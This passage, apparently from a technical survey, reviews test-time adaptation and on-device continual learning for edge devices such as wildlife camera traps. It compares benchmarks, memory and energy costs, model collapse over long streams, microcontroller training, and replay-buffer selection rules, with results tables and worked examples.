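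Danilowski and colleagues also tested adaptation on only some of the classes, since a phone or camera records only what is around it. After adapting to 1,920 noisy images from two of the ten classes, SHOT scored 57.4% on all ten. On the eight classes it had not adapted to, its accuracy was 2.2 times that of the unadapted model. SHOT passed 70% with nine classes, but part of that rise comes from having more data, since each added class brought more images. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, SHOT scored 46% after adapting to two classes and 68% after six.

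A model can apply what it learns from two classes to the others because noise affects every class in the same way. Accuracy on the adaptation images can easily mislead. It jumped with three classes because the unadapted network labeled many noisy images "frog", and the randomly chosen classes included frogs in four of the five runs.

Mixing corruptions removed most of the benefit of adaptation. When the adaptation set held 960 images from each of several corruptions, no method improved much on the unadapted model, and SHOT usually did worse. Danilowski and colleagues attribute this to images with different corruptions mixing in feature space, so that the clusters no longer match the classes. On PACS, however, SHOT gained from mixed styles. A camera that fills its buffer over a month collects frames from clear days, fog and night, so its data is closer to the mixed test than to the single-corruption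 one.

SHOT's accuracy fell from 79.9% on images with one corruption to 39.1% on images with three. Part of that drop occurred because the images were harder, since three corruptions also lower a fixed model's accuracy.

Danilowski and colleagues measured the methods on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer. SHOT's peak memory was 1.08 times that of running the model without adaptation, and T3A's was 1.05 times. SAR used the most processor time. The pattern was similar on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small board with a graphics processor. The Pi they used has eight gigabytes of memory, thousands of times as much as a microcontroller, so these low ratios do not show that the methods would fit on one.

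### When adaptation takes time

In most tests, the next batch waits until the model has finished adapting. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods without that wait on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, using ResNet-50 on a desktop graphics card and batches of 64 images. Prediction alone took about 39 milliseconds per batch, compared with 97 for Tent and 195 for SAR. Backpropagation after the prediction took up nearly all of the extra time and delays the next batch.

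The benchmark scored each method under three kinds of time pressure. With hard deadlines, batches arrive at a fixed rate and the device loses any that it can't process in time. The score is the share of batches served multiplied by the accuracy on them. At the fastest rate, ETA, a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive images when updating the model, was 45.6% accurate on the 41% of batches it served, so it scored 18.7%.

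The interactive protocol loses no batches, but late answers are worth less. If d is the delay beyond normal prediction time, λ is the normal time and T is the longest wait a user finds acceptable, each answer's value is multiplied by

1 / (1 + d/(T − λ)).

Tent's delay is about 57 milliseconds. With T at 50 and λ at 39.9, its answers keep 15% of their value, which reduces its 42.9% accuracy to a score of 6.5%.

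The budget protocol limits the total extra time adaptation may take, after which the model stays frozen. This table gives average scores, in per cent, across all 15 corruptions under each protocol's strictest setting.

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | No time limit | Hard deadlines | Interactive | One-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 39 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Recomputed statistics | 41 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
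| Tent | 97 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 98 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT, without pseudo-labels | 121 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| CMF | 160 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| SAR | 195 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Without a time limit, CMF, which blends the adapting model with the original, was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions, and ETA was never first. Across 240 combinations of corruption and time pressure, ETA came first in 103 and CMF in only 29. When batches arrived at the fastest rate, the ranking of methods under hard deadlines had a correlation of −0.19 with the ranking without a time limit. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the correlation was 0.97, so slow methods lose little if the device has enough idle time.

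The first two protocols suit video and interactive apps. A camera trap may take no photographs for hours, so its main limit is the battery, which the budget protocol reflects most closely. The risk in that protocol comes from freezing the model when the budget runs out. Most of the gradient-based methods used up their one-second budget within about 20 batches, and the frozen model then scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalisation statistics that had too few batches to settle. SHOT, which kept the training statistics, still scored 32%. BoTTA also freezes its models, and SHOT again did well there while Tent and SAR needed far more data, possibly for a related reason.

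The results come from one random seed and the methods' default settings, with each method restarted for every corruption. Rankings also changed on a Raspberry Pi 5, where backpropagation is relatively slower, so a practitioner can't assume that a ranking from one machine holds on another.

### Adapting to one image at a time

LeanTTA, by Dong, Kwon and colleagues, avoids both the memory cost of backpropagation and the need for a batch. For each image, at each normalisation layer, it computes the average μₜ of every channel and blends it with the stored training average μₛ:

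μ_b = 0.9 μₛ + 0.1 μₜ.

It then measures how far the blend has moved from the training data. For each channel it squares the difference between μ_b and μₛ and divides by the training variance. It adds these up over the channels to get a total D, and sets d = 1 − e^(−D), a number between 0 and 1. The average it finally uses is

μ_new = dλ μₛ + (1 − dλ) μ_b,

where λ is now a fixed constant that limits how far the average can go back to the training value. The variances get the same treatment. After normalising the image, the layer returns to its original statistics, so no error can carry over to the next one.

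The method is deliberately cautious. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, each with a training average of 0 and a variance of 1, and λ is 0.5. If an image moves every channel's average to 0.5, the layer corrects for about 9% of the change. If it moves every average to 2, the layer corrects for only about 5%, because a large difference may come from an unusual subject rather than the conditions.

Dong and colleagues ran it with ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million parameters, on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W. Corruption types and severities came in random order in the abrupt test and changed slowly in the gradual test. The third dataset, Warblr, consists of recordings that members of the public made on their phones, and the model has to detect birdsong in them.

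| Method | Batch size | CIFAR-10-C, abrupt | CIFAR-10-C, gradual | ImageNet-C, abrupt | ImageNet-C, gradual | Birdsong (F1) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 44.7 |
| Tent | 1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| Tent | 64 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 73.2 | 101.1 |
| EATA | 64 | 75.3 | 83.0 | 37.0 | 46.7 | 69.1 | 100.3 |
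| LeanTTA | 1 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 72.5 | 44.7 |

With one image at a time, Tent's accuracy fell to chance on both image collections. LeanTTA gained about three points on each and 1.4 on birdsong. EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters, gained much more under gradual change, by about 12 points on ImageNet-C, but it needed batches of 64 and more than twice the memory. LeanTTA is therefore a good choice when images arrive one at a time and conditions change abruptly, but a weak one when a device can wait for a large batch from stable conditions.

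An eight-bit version of LeanTTA, which stores each parameter in one byte, needed 11.2 MB, the same as the eight-bit model without adaptation. Developers normally merge normalisation layers into the layers before them to save time, but the normalisation statistics can then no longer be adjusted. When Dong and colleagues adapted only the first half of the layers and merged the rest, the time per image fell from 0.18 to 0.12 seconds, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 on ImageNet-C. With every layer merged and no adaptation, the model took 0.07 seconds, so adapting half the layers still nearly doubled the time per image.

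### Collapse over long streams

A model can reach zero entropy, the lowest possible, by giving the same answer to every image with complete confidence, but it is then useless. Each confident but wrong prediction can move the model closer to that state, making its next predictions worse. Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation.

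Earlier benchmarks were too short to reveal this reliably, so Press and colleagues built one with 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions, and over successive images one grows stronger as the other fades, as when fog turns to rain. They mixed the corruptions so that a fixed ResNet-50 kept roughly the same accuracy throughout, about 34% in the easy version, 17% in the medium one and 2% in the hard one. They also tested a baseline called RDumb, which runs ETA and resets the model to its original parameters every 1,000 batches.

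| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Resets raised ETA's accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9% on the medium stream. They also did better than the safeguards in CoTTA, which restores a random 0.1% of the parameters at each step, and slightly better than the penalty in EATA. With a vision transformer on the medium stream, EATA scored 38.5%, below the fixed model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. A reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors, but it limits the buildup of errors to 1,000 steps. Recomputed statistics can't collapse this way because they start afresh with each batch.

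The average StreamTrap camera would never reach a first reset set at a thousand batches of 64 images, because that is 64,000 images, about ten times what the camera collects in its whole record. However, a device that adapts on small batches takes more steps per image, and those steps are noisier.

#### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are designed to reset only when necessary. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, track how strongly the model's predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration in a batch rises above its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and the larger the excess, the more layers they reset. A regulariser then pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier conditions back towards their accumulated values.

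ROID, a method that keeps blending the original parameters into the adapted ones, scored 51.4% on the easy stream, 42.8% on the medium and 22.2% on the hard with selective resets. With fixed resets, it scored 49.7%, 40.1% and 15.4%. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of the hard stream, which may favour selective resets there, where their gain was largest. The difference was small on a repeated sequence of four image styles without added corruptions. ROID scored 46.2% alone, 46.0% with fixed resets and 46.5% with selective resets, against 32.5% for the unadapted model.

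A passing herd would also concentrate a camera's predictions on one species. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets improved accuracy in their test, but their model had plenty of images to recover with after each one. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses alarms based on the entropy and distribution of predictions, and gained two to three points over RDumb on medium streams of a million images.

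The choice of network mattered about as much as any of these refinements. In Lim and colleagues' tests, a vision transformer with no adaptation scored 54.9% on the easy stream, above the best adapted ResNet-50. The two were about equal on the medium stream, where the transformer scored 41.7% and the ResNet-50 42.8%. The adapted ResNet-50 was clearly better only on the hard stream, at 22.2% against 14.8%. Adaptation raised the transformer's scores to 61.5%, 53.6% and 28.1%. But the transformer has more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet-50.

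Many methods, CoTTA among them, guard against collapse with two copies of the model. A student learns from the pseudo-labels of a teacher, and the teacher's parameters move slowly towards the student's:

teacher ← β × teacher + (1 − β) × student.

β is usually 0.999. After n steps, the original parameters have a weight of βⁿ in the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of what past students learned, including their mistakes. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested the simplest remedy, which is to set β to 1 and never change the teacher. The student still learns, because it has to match the teacher across differently altered versions of the same image.

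Accuracy was averaged over five long streams, three with corruptions and two with changes of style, such as paintings and sketches. AdaContrast, in the table, is a teacher–student method.

| Method | Batches of 64 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Recomputed statistics | 46.4% | 42.1% |
| Tent | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| AdaContrast, usual teacher | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 50.4% | 48.8% |
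| EATA | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| RDumb | 53.3% | 46.2% |

A fixed teacher prevented most collapses in the four methods Sójka and colleagues modified, but with batches of 64 images, the 2023 baseline, which resets the model on a schedule, was still the best on average. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, fixing the teacher cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, because a student tied to the original model can't move far from it. CoTTA's advantage over the fixed-teacher version may be temporary, though. After 100 repeats, CoTTA with an even slower-moving teacher had much lower accuracy than the fixed-teacher version.

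Batch size also affected whether adaptation helped on natural images. On the drawings, paintings and sketches in DomainNet, the fixed model scored 54.7%. With batches of ten, RDumb scored 51.5%, EATA 54.0% and recomputed statistics 49.6%, all worse than the fixed model. AdaContrast with a fixed teacher scored 63.2%.

### Corrupted photographs and real sites

According to *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), corrupted image collections are the most common tests in papers on test-time adaptation. A corrupted image keeps the original's label, so researchers can produce millions of labelled images and vary one condition at a time. The collections are also good for exposing failures and measuring the computing resources a method uses. A developer has good reason to keep a method off a device that will run unattended for years if the method collapses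 when one corruption changes smoothly into another, even with plenty of images and every class present.

Success on these tests is weaker evidence that a method will work at a real site. A corruption changes p(x) without changing the subject of the photograph, as a dirty lens or a noisy sensor does. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes corruptions as low-level disturbances of the imaging process, and contrasts them with higher-level shifts in how and where images originate. ImageNet-C's "snow" adds flakes to a photograph taken in any season, but at a real site snow covers the ground, some species leave and others turn white. When species are missing from an interval, as in Jeon and colleagues' records, a loss that rewards varied predictions, such as SHOT's, could push the model towards predicting species that are absent.

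The severity of the corruptions also exaggerates the benefit of adaptation. In Tempora, the best method raised accuracy from the fixed ResNet-50's 2.6% to 39.3% on impulse noise, but only from 59.1% to 68.0% on altered brightness. BioCLIP 2 already averages 84.3% at the StreamTrap cameras, so adaptation has less accuracy to recover there and a bad update can lose more.

Evidence from natural shifts is thinner and less favourable. Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, tested existing label-free methods on naturally occurring shifts in animal sounds. The methods ranked differently than on standard image benchmarks, and some did worse than no adaptation. In Dong and colleagues' birdsong test, EATA and SAR, with batches of 64, also scored about two points below the fixed model. BoTTA, Tempora, LeanTTA and the studies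 of collapse do not replay a dated record from a single site, so they do not show how much of the accuracy lost over a season a camera could recover from its own unlabelled images.

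## Hardware measurements: what memory allows a device to store and train

Memory is the first limit on whether a device can run any of these updates, because training needs far more of it than prediction does. When a device only makes predictions, it can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. During training, it has to keep those outputs until backpropagation, which goes through the layers in reverse order, uses them again.

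A layer that outputs 32 channels of 112 by 112 values produces 401,408 numbers per image, or 1.6 MB at the usual four bytes each. For a batch of 32 images, the device must hold 51 MB for this layer alone. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, trained networks on a microcontroller with 320 KB of working memory, a fifth of what this layer needs for one image.

Only some of the parameters cause this cost. A simple layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is its input, W its weights and b its biases, the constants it adds at the end. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, which measures how fast the loss changes as each output rises. Then

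gradient for W = G·xᵀ, and gradient for b = G.

With inputs of 2 and 3 and G = 0.5, the gradients for the two weights are 1.0 and 1.5, and the gradient for the bias is 0.5. Only the weight updates require the inputs x, so the device can discard the 1.6 MB feature map if it is the input to a layer whose weights stay frozen. The device needs to keep at most one bit per value, about 50 KB in total, to record where the network clipped a value at its limit.

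A microcontroller keeps its weights in flash memory, which is read-only while the program runs, so the device also needs working memory to hold a copy of every weight it changes.

### What a memory figure leaves out

Pavan and colleagues write the memory a learner needs at any moment as a sum:

total = feature extractor + buffer + update rule + model.

The buffer's memory use is the number of stored examples multiplied by the size of each. They find that it is often the largest of the four terms and that papers often omit it. Papers on more efficient backpropagation, for example, usually report only the memory used by the model and the update rule.

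Lin and colleagues' training program needed 141 KB of memory. In their demonstration, the chip learned to tell whether a person was in view from 100 photographs that the researchers presented to its camera. At the system's resolution of 128 by 128 pixels, a colour image takes 49 KB, so storing all 100 would take 4.9 MB, about 35 times as much memory as the training. The chip didn't need to store them because the researchers were showing them to it. A camera in a forest has nobody presenting images to it, so it must store any that it will learn from later.

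### Which hardware has supported which kind of learning

The three regimes in the survey need different amounts of memory, and continual learning needs the most because of its replay buffer. These differences largely explain which hardware researchers have used for each regime.

| Hardware | Memory | Active power | One change at deployment | Concept drift | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
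| Processors inside sensors, and the simplest microcontrollers | 8–520 KB | 1–50 mW | Nearly all the systems | One system | None |
| Standard microcontrollers | 60–512 KB | 20–600 mW | Most of the systems | Two systems | One system |
| Multi-core low-power chips | 15 KB–64 MB | 10–66 mW | Most of the systems | None | Most of the systems |

The power figures for the first two classes are estimates from data sheets. The smallest processor has 8 KB of memory and sits inside a motion sensor. One system used it to learn a wearer's gestures, and another used it to correct the sensor's temperature drift.

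Pavan and colleagues attribute the lack of multi-core systems for concept drift to the separation between research communities, not to hardware limits. Microcontrollers with a built-in neural accelerator are missing from the table, probably because their software supports prediction but not training. The multi-core chips are also hard to buy and program. A camera that sees the same seasons return needs continual learning, which is the regime with the least support on ordinary microcontrollers.

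### Fitting training into a quarter of a megabyte

Freezing the feature extractor and updating only the final classifier is the way to train on a small chip that takes the least memory. No gradient passes back through the extractor, so the device doesn't have to store its feature maps. Lin and colleagues compared this method with more extensive updates on three networks of 250,000 to 480,000 parameters. They pretrained the networks on ImageNet and adapted them to eight other image collections, including ones of cars, birds and flowers. They measured memory on the microcontroller but simulated most of the training on graphics cards, after checking that both gave similar accuracy.

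Updating only the classifier gave the lowest accuracy. Updating biases as well raised it, but the gain soon levelled off as the updates covered more layers. Updating all the parameters in the last layers generally gave higher accuracy the more layers were included, but for one of the networks, updating just the last two blocks took more than 256 KB of extra memory.

Their sparse update changes only the parameters that improve accuracy enough to justify the memory they need. Before deployment, they measured how much accuracy improves when one more layer's weights become trainable, for each layer and for different fractions of its channels. A search then picked the combination with the largest total gain that fits the memory limit. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the search took under ten minutes because it only added up gains they had already measured.

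Early layers have large feature maps and late layers have many weights, so the middle layers take the least memory to train. With a limit of 100 KB, the chosen scheme for one network froze the first 20 layers, updated the biases of the last 22, and updated some or all of the weights in six. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the sparse update reached an average accuracy of about 72% with 138 KB of extra memory, the best accuracy of the four methods it compares. Updating the last layers in full took 3.6 times as much memory, about 500 KB.

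Storing numbers in one byte instead of four cuts memory further, but it disrupts training. Suppose a weight of 0.50 is stored as the integer 50, with a scale s of 0.01. Its gradient is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so training should raise the weight by 0.02 and the integer by 2. But the gradient with respect to the integer is s times as large, or −0.002, so the step is only 0.0002, which rounds to zero. The step is too small by a factor of 1/s², here 10,000. Lin and colleagues multiply each gradient by that factor, which moves the integer to 52.

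This table shows what that correction and three other choices did for accuracy.

| Choice | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the 8-bit gradients | 64.9% | 73.5% | None |
| Keeping the classifier in 32-bit numbers | 71.2% | 73.5% | Slight |
| Momentum, when training on one image at a time | 72.3% | 71.5% | Doubles the memory for changed weights |
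| Accumulating gradients over several images | 86.6% | 89.1% | From 160 to 188 KB |

The first two rows are averages over all eight collections. Training in 32-bit numbers scored 73.3%, so 8-bit training did no worse once the gradients had the right scale. The third row covers five of the collections. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, usually helps, but it slightly hurt results when training on one image at a time, which is all a small chip can do.

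The last row is for detecting whether a person is in the picture. With only two possible answers, a single image gives a noisy gradient, so the device adds up the gradients from several images before updating the network. The sum takes the same amount of memory however many images go into it. The result was slightly better than the 88.7% the same network reached when its developers trained it on a server.

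Peak memory fell from 303 MB with standard PyTorch to 141 KB. Sparse updates reduced it by a factor of seven to nine, and reordering the calculations so that the device applies each gradient and discards it at once brought the total reduction to a factor of about 20. Most of the remaining factor of about 100 comes from replacing PyTorch with a small program compiled in advance and from using 8-bit numbers. PyTorch's own memory use probably also explains why adaptation with SHOT added only 8% to peak memory in the Raspberry Pi tests of Danilowski and colleagues.

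These results have limits for a device facing drift. Each test adapts a model only once, to a new set of classes, which is the single-change regime. The developers also choose the trainable layers before deployment. The same choice worked well for Lin and colleagues on all eight collections, but the layers that matter for telling car models apart may not be the ones that matter when a lens fogs up.

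The best recipe for retraining on a camera's own images relies on low-rank adaptation, but this method did not work on the microcontroller. It trains two thin matrices alongside the frozen weights. Adding their product to those weights creates a full-sized set of changed weights that must fit in working memory. Keeping the matrices separate avoids this, but they start from random values, and Lin and colleagues found them hard to train in 8-bit form.

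Pavan and colleagues list later extensions of sparse updates, including methods that select channels or individual parameters and methods that avoid the backward pass. *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) describes a new accelerator chip that updates only 1% of the weights for each task. But none of the surveyed systems built for a real application uses any of these methods. Pavan and colleagues' explanation is that such papers make one part of the learner more efficient, when the main obstacle may be the buffer or the lack of labels.

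### Storing features instead of images

An uncompressed colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786 KB, so 1,000 of them take 786 MB. If a frozen extractor turns each image into a vector of 1,280 numbers, 1,000 vectors take about 5 MB. For the average StreamTrap camera, with 5,900 images, the images take 4.6 GB and the vectors take 30 MB. Either set fits easily on a memory card, but the vectors are much easier to keep in working memory. Replaying vectors is also faster, because the device doesn't have to run the extractor again on every old image.

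This saving restricts what the device can learn. If an update changes the early layers, the stored vectors no longer match what the extractor produces, and replaying them trains the classifier on features it will never receive. Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, dealt with this by storing the output of a middle layer, slowing down learning in all the layers below it, and training the layers above it at full speed. Most later systems freeze the lower layers completely. The device can then learn that a certain pattern of features means "hyena", but it cannot update the extractor to produce clearer features when mist blurs them.

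Making the cut earlier in the network therefore leaves more layers to train but produces larger vectors. Guedes and colleagues quote results for an earlier system, quantised latent replay, at two cuts. With a cut near the end of the network, it needed a 3 MB buffer and reached 67.2% accuracy. With a cut eight layers earlier, it needed a 98 MB buffer and reached 75.2%.

### How far stored features compress

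*LifeLearner* (Kwon, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) compresses stored features in two steps. More than 90% of the values in its feature vectors are zero, so the first step stores one bit per value to mark whether it is zero, and then only the non-zero values. For 1,000 values with 900 zeros, this takes 525 bytes instead of 4,000.

The second step, product quantisation, splits the remaining values into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a table of typical pieces, which the developers prepare in advance. A piece of 32 values shrinks from 128 bytes to one.

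They tested the system on classes that its extractor had not been trained on, with 30 labelled examples of each. In one test, it learned 30 kinds of object in small photographs, and in another ten spoken commands. The device learned the classes one after another. These are the results as Kwon and colleagues added each part of the system, with energy measured on a Jetson Nano board:

| Version | Objects: accuracy | Memory | Energy | Commands: accuracy | Memory |
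|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 27.2% | 39.7 MB | 1.6 kJ | 42.9% | 10.2 MB |
| Replay of uncompressed features | 45.2% | 53.9 MB | 2.0 kJ | 71.3% | 12.0 MB |
| Replay of compressed features | 44.6% | 40.4 MB | 2.2 kJ | 70.7% | 10.3 MB |
| The same with 8-bit numbers (LifeLearner) | 44.3% | 15.5 MB | 1.9 kJ | 65.6% | 3.4 MB |

Replay accounts for nearly all the gain in accuracy, and with compression it needs little memory. Compression reduced the features of all 900 photographs from about 14 MB to less than 1 MB and lowered accuracy by about half a point. Most of the remaining saving comes from 8-bit numbers, which lowered accuracy on the spoken commands by five points. The paper's headline memory saving of up to 179 times is relative to an unusually large rival that needed 608 MB for the spoken commands. Compared with ordinary training on all the classes at once, the saving is about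 threefold, and accuracy was 2.8 points lower on average.

Kwon and colleagues also built a much smaller version for a microcontroller, limited to 512 KB of working memory. It appears to be the only continual learner on a standard microcontroller in Pavan and colleagues' survey. On the photographs, it used 236 KB and 0.195 joules to learn a class from ten examples, about 50% more energy than the 0.128 joules used to run the feature extractor alone, but its accuracy was only 39.3%. On the spoken commands, its accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 20.9% for the same network without replay.

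*Memory Efficient Continual Learning for Edge-Based Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares product quantisation with storing images, plain features and 8-bit features for a system that flags unusual images.

### Where the buffer sits, and what replay costs in energy

Many chips have a small memory on the chip and a larger one beside it. Reading from the larger one takes much more energy and time. *Chameleon* (Aggarwal, Binici and Mitra) divides the replay buffer between the two. A short-term store of 0.3 MB stays on the chip, and the device replays all of it with every new batch of ten images. A long-term store, 10 to 15 times as large, stays off the chip, and the device draws a few examples from it once every ten batches.

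For the short-term store, the device favours the classes that its user meets most often and the images on which the model gave the correct answer a low score. The long-term store keeps the same number of examples of every class. To choose each example, the device averages the stored features of the class and picks the image whose predictions differ most from those for the average.

The test model learned to recognise the same 50 household objects as the background and lighting changed, which is closer to drift at a single site than learning new classes is. Chameleon reached about 79.5% accuracy, compared with about 15% for training on each new batch alone and less than 65% for two standard replay methods with similarly small buffers. On a reprogrammable chip, latent replay with a single large buffer used up to seven times as much time and energy as Chameleon. The 0.3 MB doesn't include the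 long-term store, which needs 3 to 4.5 MB by the stated ratio. Chameleon's preference for common classes suits a household robot, but a camera meant to find rare animals would have to rely on the long-term store. An unrelated chip design, also called *Chameleon* (2025), learns new classes from a few examples of sequential data such as sound.

On larger boards, energy limits training before memory does. Ma, Jeong and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Cost-effective On-device Continual Learning over Memory Hierarchy with Miro*, using two Nvidia Jetson boards with 8 and 16 GB of memory. They kept some old images in working memory and the rest on a storage card, and swapped images between the two during training. The swapping drew about 0.1 of the 10 to 15 watts used in total. Replacing 20% of the old images in memory on each pass through the data gave most of the possible gain in accuracy,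 so a device can train on old images from an inexpensive card with little extra energy.

Training itself uses the most energy. The device goes through every image in working memory about 70 times, so energy use grows in proportion to the size of the buffer. A larger buffer often doesn't improve accuracy. Raising the number of old images in memory from 18,000 to 30,000 made no noticeable difference. In one example, a buffer of 3,000 images came within two points of the accuracy of one with 15,000 and used about a fifth of the energy.

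The best split between new and old images changed from one task to the next, so Miro searches for it on each task. It tries 14 random settings for five passes on 5% of the data, drops those with low accuracy, and keeps the one that gains the most accuracy per joule. These trials add 7 to 10% to the energy used. Miro used 7 to 66% less energy than the alternatives that Ma and colleagues built for comparison, and was 1 to 15 percentage points more accurate.

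Energy figures from different papers are hard to compare because, as Pavan and colleagues found, papers variously report energy per image, per batch, per pass through the data, per update or per complete run. None of the work on concept drift in their survey reports energy, although a device that updates for years would use energy for updates repeatedly.

### Learning by day and retraining on the charger

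Ma and colleagues argue against delaying training until a device is charging, because some changes need a quick response. Guedes and colleagues delay only the heavy part of the work until then. Their design, Hypnos, pairs a small device with a charger that has its own memory and processor.

During the day, the device runs a frozen extractor on each image and, without backpropagation, updates the prototype classifier described earlier, which keeps a running average of features for each class. It also compresses each image's features from 31.3 KB to 784 bytes with product quantisation and stores them. At night, the charger collects the day's features and adds them to a 5.5 MB buffer of 7,000 examples. It then retrains the upper layers on a mixture of old and new examples and sends the result back to the device.

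The test is harder than the one for Aggarwal and colleagues' system because the same 50 objects arrive in 391 small batches, and most are new to the model when they first appear. Guedes and colleagues compare quantised latent replay, at its two cuts, with two versions of Hypnos that differ in the precision of the numbers passed between layers.

| | Hypnos, 8-bit | Hypnos, 16-bit | Latent replay, early cut | Latent replay, late cut |
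|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.6% | 81.6% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Memory on the device | 4.4 MB | 4.7 MB | 107 MB | 6.0 MB |
| Time per image on the device | 7.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.4 s | 0.07 s |
| Energy per image on the device | 0.26 J | 0.35 J | 0.51 J | Under 0.005 J |

Hypnos's newer extractor could account for some of its lead in accuracy. But when Guedes and colleagues ran both learning methods on the same network with 32-bit numbers, their method was at least as accurate at every cut. It also takes about a quarter as many training steps as latent replay, and each step needs about a twentieth of the computation of a latent replay step with the early cut.

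The frozen extractor takes up nearly all of the 7.8 seconds, so the device would take almost as long to process each image without learning. This fits Pavan and colleagues' conclusion that faster prediction would currently help on-device learning more than faster backpropagation. A burst of ten photographs would take 78 seconds to process. While the device was charging, retraining took about 1.5 seconds per new image, or two and a half minutes for a day with 100 images.

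Guedes and colleagues ran Hypnos on a reprogrammable chip and estimated the power and speed it would have if it were manufactured as its own chip. The ordinary processor on the same board acted as the charger, and the energy figures exclude the energy that processor used. Like Kwon, Aggarwal and their colleagues, they trained on correct labels for every image, so the results show that learning can fit on such a device but not where its labels would come from.

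This division of work suits a phone or watch that someone charges every night. A camera trap whose owner changes the batteries twice a year would retrain only then. Between changes, it would depend on its running averages, which are slow to follow drift.

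## Prototype systems that choose their data and their moment to retrain

A device that can retrain occasionally still needs rules for which images to learn from, where to get their labels and when to train. Researchers have built prototypes that make these decisions without human input. In tests of these prototypes, the source of the labels has affected accuracy far more than the rule for choosing images.

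### Rules for filling a buffer

If a camera has taken 5,900 images, about the StreamTrap average, but has room for only 100, the simplest rule is to keep the newest 100. This is the sliding window from learning theory, and it suits a pressure sensor that ages steadily. On a camera, though, the newest 100 images may be ten bursts of ten frames that all show the same herd, so an update would train on only one species in one week's weather.

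Uniform random selection gives every image so far the same chance of being in the buffer. The device can't know in advance how many images will arrive, so it uses reservoir sampling. It keeps the first k images. When the n-th image arrives, with n larger than k, it draws a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is k or less, the new image replaces the one in that slot, and otherwise the device discards it. The new image therefore enters with probability k/n. An older image was in the buffer with probability k/(n − 1), and this step evicts a stored image with probability 1/n, so its chance of still being there is

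k/(n − 1) × (1 − 1/n) = k/n,

the same as the newcomer's.

This rule favours past conditions and common species. After ten months without snow and one month with it, only about nine of the 100 stored images show snow. At a camera where the two rarest species account for 49 of the 5,900 images, they together fill less than one slot on average.

Class-balanced selection gives each species an equal number of slots in the buffer. A model trained on that buffer will predict rare species more often than their numbers justify, as with balanced softmax. The rule also needs labels. If the device uses its own predictions instead, a hyena misclassified as a wildebeest competes for a wildebeest slot, and a species the model never predicts gets no slots.

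Other rules score each image by how much the model could learn from it, usually using the entropy of the model's prediction. According to *Active Learning for Deep Neural Networks on Edge Devices* (2021), most studies of these methods assume that every candidate image is useful, but a device's stream includes unclear, blurred and redundant images. A badly blurred frame has high entropy, but the model can learn little from it.

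Another score is the size of the gradient, which measures how far one training step on the image would move the model. For the final layer, the gradient is (p − y)·zᵀ, where p lists the predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the labelled species and 0 for the others, and z is the feature vector. Suppose the model predicts wildebeest with 90% probability and hyena with 10%. If the label is "wildebeest", p − y is (−0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.14. If the label is "hyena", it is (0.9, −0.9), which has length 1.27, nine times as large. Selecting images with large gradients finds the model's real mistakes, but it also finds every mislabelled image.

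Without labels, the device has to use its own prediction as y. The score is then largest when the two probabilities are equal, so it becomes another measure of uncertainty and is low for images the model confidently misclassifies.

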